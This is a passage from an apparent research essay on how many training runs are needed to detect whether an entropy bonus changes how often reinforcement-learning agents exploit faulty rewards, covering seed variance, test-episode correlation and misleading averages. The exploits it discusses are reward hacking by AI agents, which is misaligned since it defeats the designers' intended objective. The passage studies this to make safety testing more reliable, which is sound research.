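| Falls from 50% to 10% | 20 |
| Falls from 50% to 30% | 93 |
| Falls from 50% to 40% | 388 |
| Falls from 20% to 10% | 199 |

Detecting a fall from 50% to 30% takes 186 runs in total. These would take about 124 GPU hours in the small mazes and about 7,400 in the original ones. With ten runs per setting, the chance of detecting this fall is about 14%.

A few runs are not enough to estimate the true exploit rate precisely. If 71% of runs exploit, three runs will all be free of exploits 2.5% of the time, so the exact 95% confidence interval for zero exploits in three runs extends from 0% to 71%. The upper limit is 31% for zero in ten runs and 3.6% for zero in 100. If all three runs exploit, the interval extends from 29% to 100%. Çağatan and Zhao used three seeds for their 7-billion-parameter model in the text gridworlds, so even identical outcomes with and without a bonus would not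 rule out a large effect.

Measuring how much each run misbehaves, instead of only whether it does, can reduce the number of runs. If results differ between runs with a standard deviation of s, detecting a change of d takes about

15.7 × (s/d)²

runs per setting. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, provides realistic values for s. Yuan trained PPO with α = 0.01 to choose doses in simulated cancer drug trials, with a penalty for each serious toxic reaction. Over five seeds, the agents gave an average of 17.7% of patients a dose above the safe limit, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. At a lower learning rate, the average was 19.1% and the standard deviation 5.5 points. Detecting a fall of 3 points would take 13 runs per setting in the first case and 53 in the second. These numbers are rough, because five runs don't measure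 a standard deviation precisely.

Results vary less between seeds in some kinds of training. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports average seed variances of 0.0025 to 0.0043 in four environments where agents learn to reach goals from previously recorded data, which correspond to standard deviations of roughly 5 to 7 percentage points in the success rate. The spread may be small because the agents don't collect their own data, so their experiences can't diverge between runs. Even so, with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point change takes 16 runs per setting, and detecting a 2-point change takes 99.

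Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they usually ran ten. Ten seeds may be enough for an average score, but not for a rare exploit. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that the usual calculations can be inaccurate when results don't meet the statistical test's assumptions. Exploit rates that cluster near 0% and 100% probably violate those assumptions.

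### Why more test episodes do not replace more runs

Testing an agent is much cheaper than training one, so a researcher might train three agents and test each for 1,000 episodes. But the 3,000 results aren't independent, because all the episodes from one run come from the same policy. If ρ is the share of the variation that lies between runs, m runs with n episodes each are worth about

mn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

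independent episodes. If each agent either always exploits or never does, ρ is 1 and the 3,000 episodes are worth 3. If only a tenth of the variation lies between runs, they are worth about 30.

Yuan tested each policy on 5,000 simulated trials. At the higher learning rate, the policies wrongly stopped an average of 3.5% of trials early. The random error in measuring one policy's rate was about 0.3 percentage points, but the standard deviation between seeds was 2.0 points. Testing on ten times as many trials would reduce the measurement error but not the variation between seeds.

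Even a precise measurement of one run can give the wrong sign for an effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two training objectives, with three seeds for each, on a measure of how much a model's behaviour depends on its stated reasoning. Every run's result was statistically significant by its own test, but for one objective the three values were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A researcher who had trained only the second seed would have confidently reported the opposite effect from the other two.

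More test episodes help when the test is very small. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma's handbook on training language models, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation grew to 500. Once the error within each run is small compared with the spread between runs, running new seeds is a better use of compute than adding test episodes.

### Ten runs at each of five entropy settings

In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) used PPO to train agents to control two chaotic systems. These were the Lorenz system, three equations that came from a model of air convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable waves such as those in flame fronts. For each system, they trained ten agents at each of five entropy settings, including zero.

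The coefficient fell steadily and reached zero a quarter of the way through training. All the agents therefore spent the last three quarters optimising the same objective, and any remaining difference must come from what the bonus did early on. The agents trained on exact observations. The researchers then added three levels of random noise to the observations and calculated

(cost with noise − cost without noise) / cost without noise

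If noise raises an agent's cost from 100 to 130, for example, the result is 0.3. Lower values mean that the agent copes better.

On both systems, agents coped better with noise as the initial α rose from zero to an intermediate value. At higher values they kept improving on the Lorenz system but got worse again on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, especially at the highest value. An experimenter who tried only zero and the highest value could have missed the gain at intermediate values.

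Ten runs per setting are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, but they could miss a more moderate effect. The experiment also concerns noisy observations, not faulty rewards. An agent that copes well with noise might also carry out an exploit more reliably.

The bonus also seemed to make the trained networks more alike. The product of the sizes of each network's layers of weights varied much less between runs with a bonus than between runs without one. The highest setting on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation was again an exception.

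### Making independent runs behave alike

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether more entropy makes independent runs behave alike. Its reasoning starts from the exponential formula. Suppose the agent in one run assigns a value of 1.0 to an exploit and 0.8 to the intended action, while the agent in another run has learned the reverse. At α = 0.02, the first agent exploits almost every time and the second almost never. At α = 0.2, the first exploits 73% of the time and the second 27%.

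They prove that the KL divergence between two such policies is at most

2 × (largest difference in estimated value) / α

This limit is 20 at α = 0.02 and 2 at α = 0.2, and the actual divergences in the example are about 10 and 0.46. The average exploit rate over the two runs is 50% at both values of α, so here a larger coefficient makes the runs more alike without making exploits rarer.

Q-value expectile disagreement (QED) raises α in states where an action's value is uncertain. A run has no access to the value estimates of other runs, so QED uses two value networks that SAC trains side by side. In each state, it samples eight actions, measures how much the two networks disagree about their values, and sets α in proportion to the larger disagreements. α never drops below the level that SAC's standard automatic tuning would choose, so the comparison is between standard entropy tuning and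 extra entropy, with no bonus-free baseline.

Hussing and colleagues tested QED on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each, using two versions of SAC. They calculated the KL divergence between every pair of runs in the states the agents visited. QED reduced this divergence by a factor of about 100, and with well-chosen settings the agents earned about as much reward as they did without it. The settings that reduced divergence the most also lowered reward, by roughly 5% in the more stable version of SAC and by more than 10% in the other. The more stable version also trains on data from a learned model of the environment.

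A lower KL divergence doesn't by itself show that agents behave more alike. For two bell-shaped policies of equal width, it is proportional to the squared distance between their centres divided by the squared width, so making both policies ten times as wide reduces it a hundredfold even if their centres don't move. To check whether the agents did behave more alike, Hussing and colleagues compared their actions over 100 steps and found that the distances between those actions also fell considerably.

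QED reduced the variance of returns between runs by up to 50% in the more stable version of SAC, but not in the other version, where some runs failed to learn. Halving the variance halves the number of runs needed for a comparison. Fixing α at a high value also made policies more alike, but it produced more runs with low returns. At the lowest divergence, the average return was about 7% lower with a fixed α than with QED.

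One cause of such failures is that a wide policy includes actions the agent has rarely or never tried, and its value estimates for these can be badly wrong. In a small test with limited recorded data, SAC learned one of two good actions at α = 0.1, but at α = 0.15 its value estimates grew out of control and it abandoned both.

None of these results measure exploits. If a reward is faulty, making runs more alike could lead the agents in all of them to exploit it, or all to behave as intended. Either way, a safety test of one run would better predict behaviour in the next. Developers who retrain an agent after a small fix would then have less reason to fear that a new seed had introduced a new behaviour.

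### The same α in different environments

Researchers can't pool runs from different environments just because they used the same α, since its effect depends on its size relative to the differences in reward, as in the exponential formula. Many programs, including the one that Langosco and colleagues used, also normalise rewards, usually by dividing them by a running estimate of how much returns vary. The divisor depends on what the agent has experienced, so the same α can have different strengths even in two runs that differ only in their seeds.

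The number of actions matters too. The maze program offers 15 actions, but 11 of them do nothing. Suppose that wasting a step lowers the normalised return by 0.02 and moving the wrong way lowers it by 0.04, because the agent has to come back. At α = 0.01, the best policy with only the four moves would choose the correct move 95% of the time. Adding the 11 useless actions lowers this to 39%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report that their agents quickly learned to use only the four moves, so a wasted step probably reduced the return by more, relative to α, than this example assumes.

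Longer tasks give an entropy reward more opportunities to accumulate. Hussing and colleagues' analysis includes a limit on how far a constant entropy reward can shift the estimated value of an action:

γ × α × ln(number of actions) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor. At α = 0.01, the limit is 1.4 with four actions and γ = 0.99, but 27 with 15 actions and γ = 0.999. Both are worst cases, and neither applies to an entropy bonus added to the loss. Even with such a bonus, longer episodes leave more room for accidents.

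Small changes to the training environment can also have a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the platform game with the coin, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents much less likely to run past it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek report that in Langosco and colleagues' original maze, shrinking the images for the agent made the line invisible about half the time and the gem invisible about a fifth of the time. The agent may have seemed to prefer the gem partly because it could see the gem more often.

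### Averages that hide opposite effects

As the earlier counting argument implies, an entropy bonus can make exploits more or less frequent, depending on how many routes lead to each outcome. In environment A, one exploit earns 1.0 and ten intended actions earn 0.8 each. In environment B, one intended action earns 1.0 and ten exploits earn 0.8 each. The table shows how often the best policy uses an exploit.

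| α | Environment A | Environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 58% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 79% | 50% |

Reporting only the average would make the bonus appear to have no effect at any α, even with thousands of runs. The two chaotic systems are a milder real example. Raising α to the highest setting helped on one and hurt on the other, which an average over both would have hidden.

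More runs in the same environments can't show how a bonus will act in a new one. If a bonus were equally likely to help or harm in each environment, it would have the same effect in all of three environments one time in four, and it would take six environments to bring this chance below 5%. This limits what Liu and colleagues' sweep over three simulated regulations could establish. Results also commonly differ between tasks in safety research. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven popular safe reinforcement learning methods, and none was best on every task.

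The choice of average also matters, because some averages can hide rare behaviour. Hussing and colleagues report their main results as interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. They used the ordinary mean to compare QED with fixed values of α because it is more sensitive to the few runs that fail. If two runs in ten exploit in every episode and the others never do, the interquartile mean of the exploit rate is zero. Leike and colleagues removed the worst quarter of their gridworld runs, which could also hide rare behaviour.
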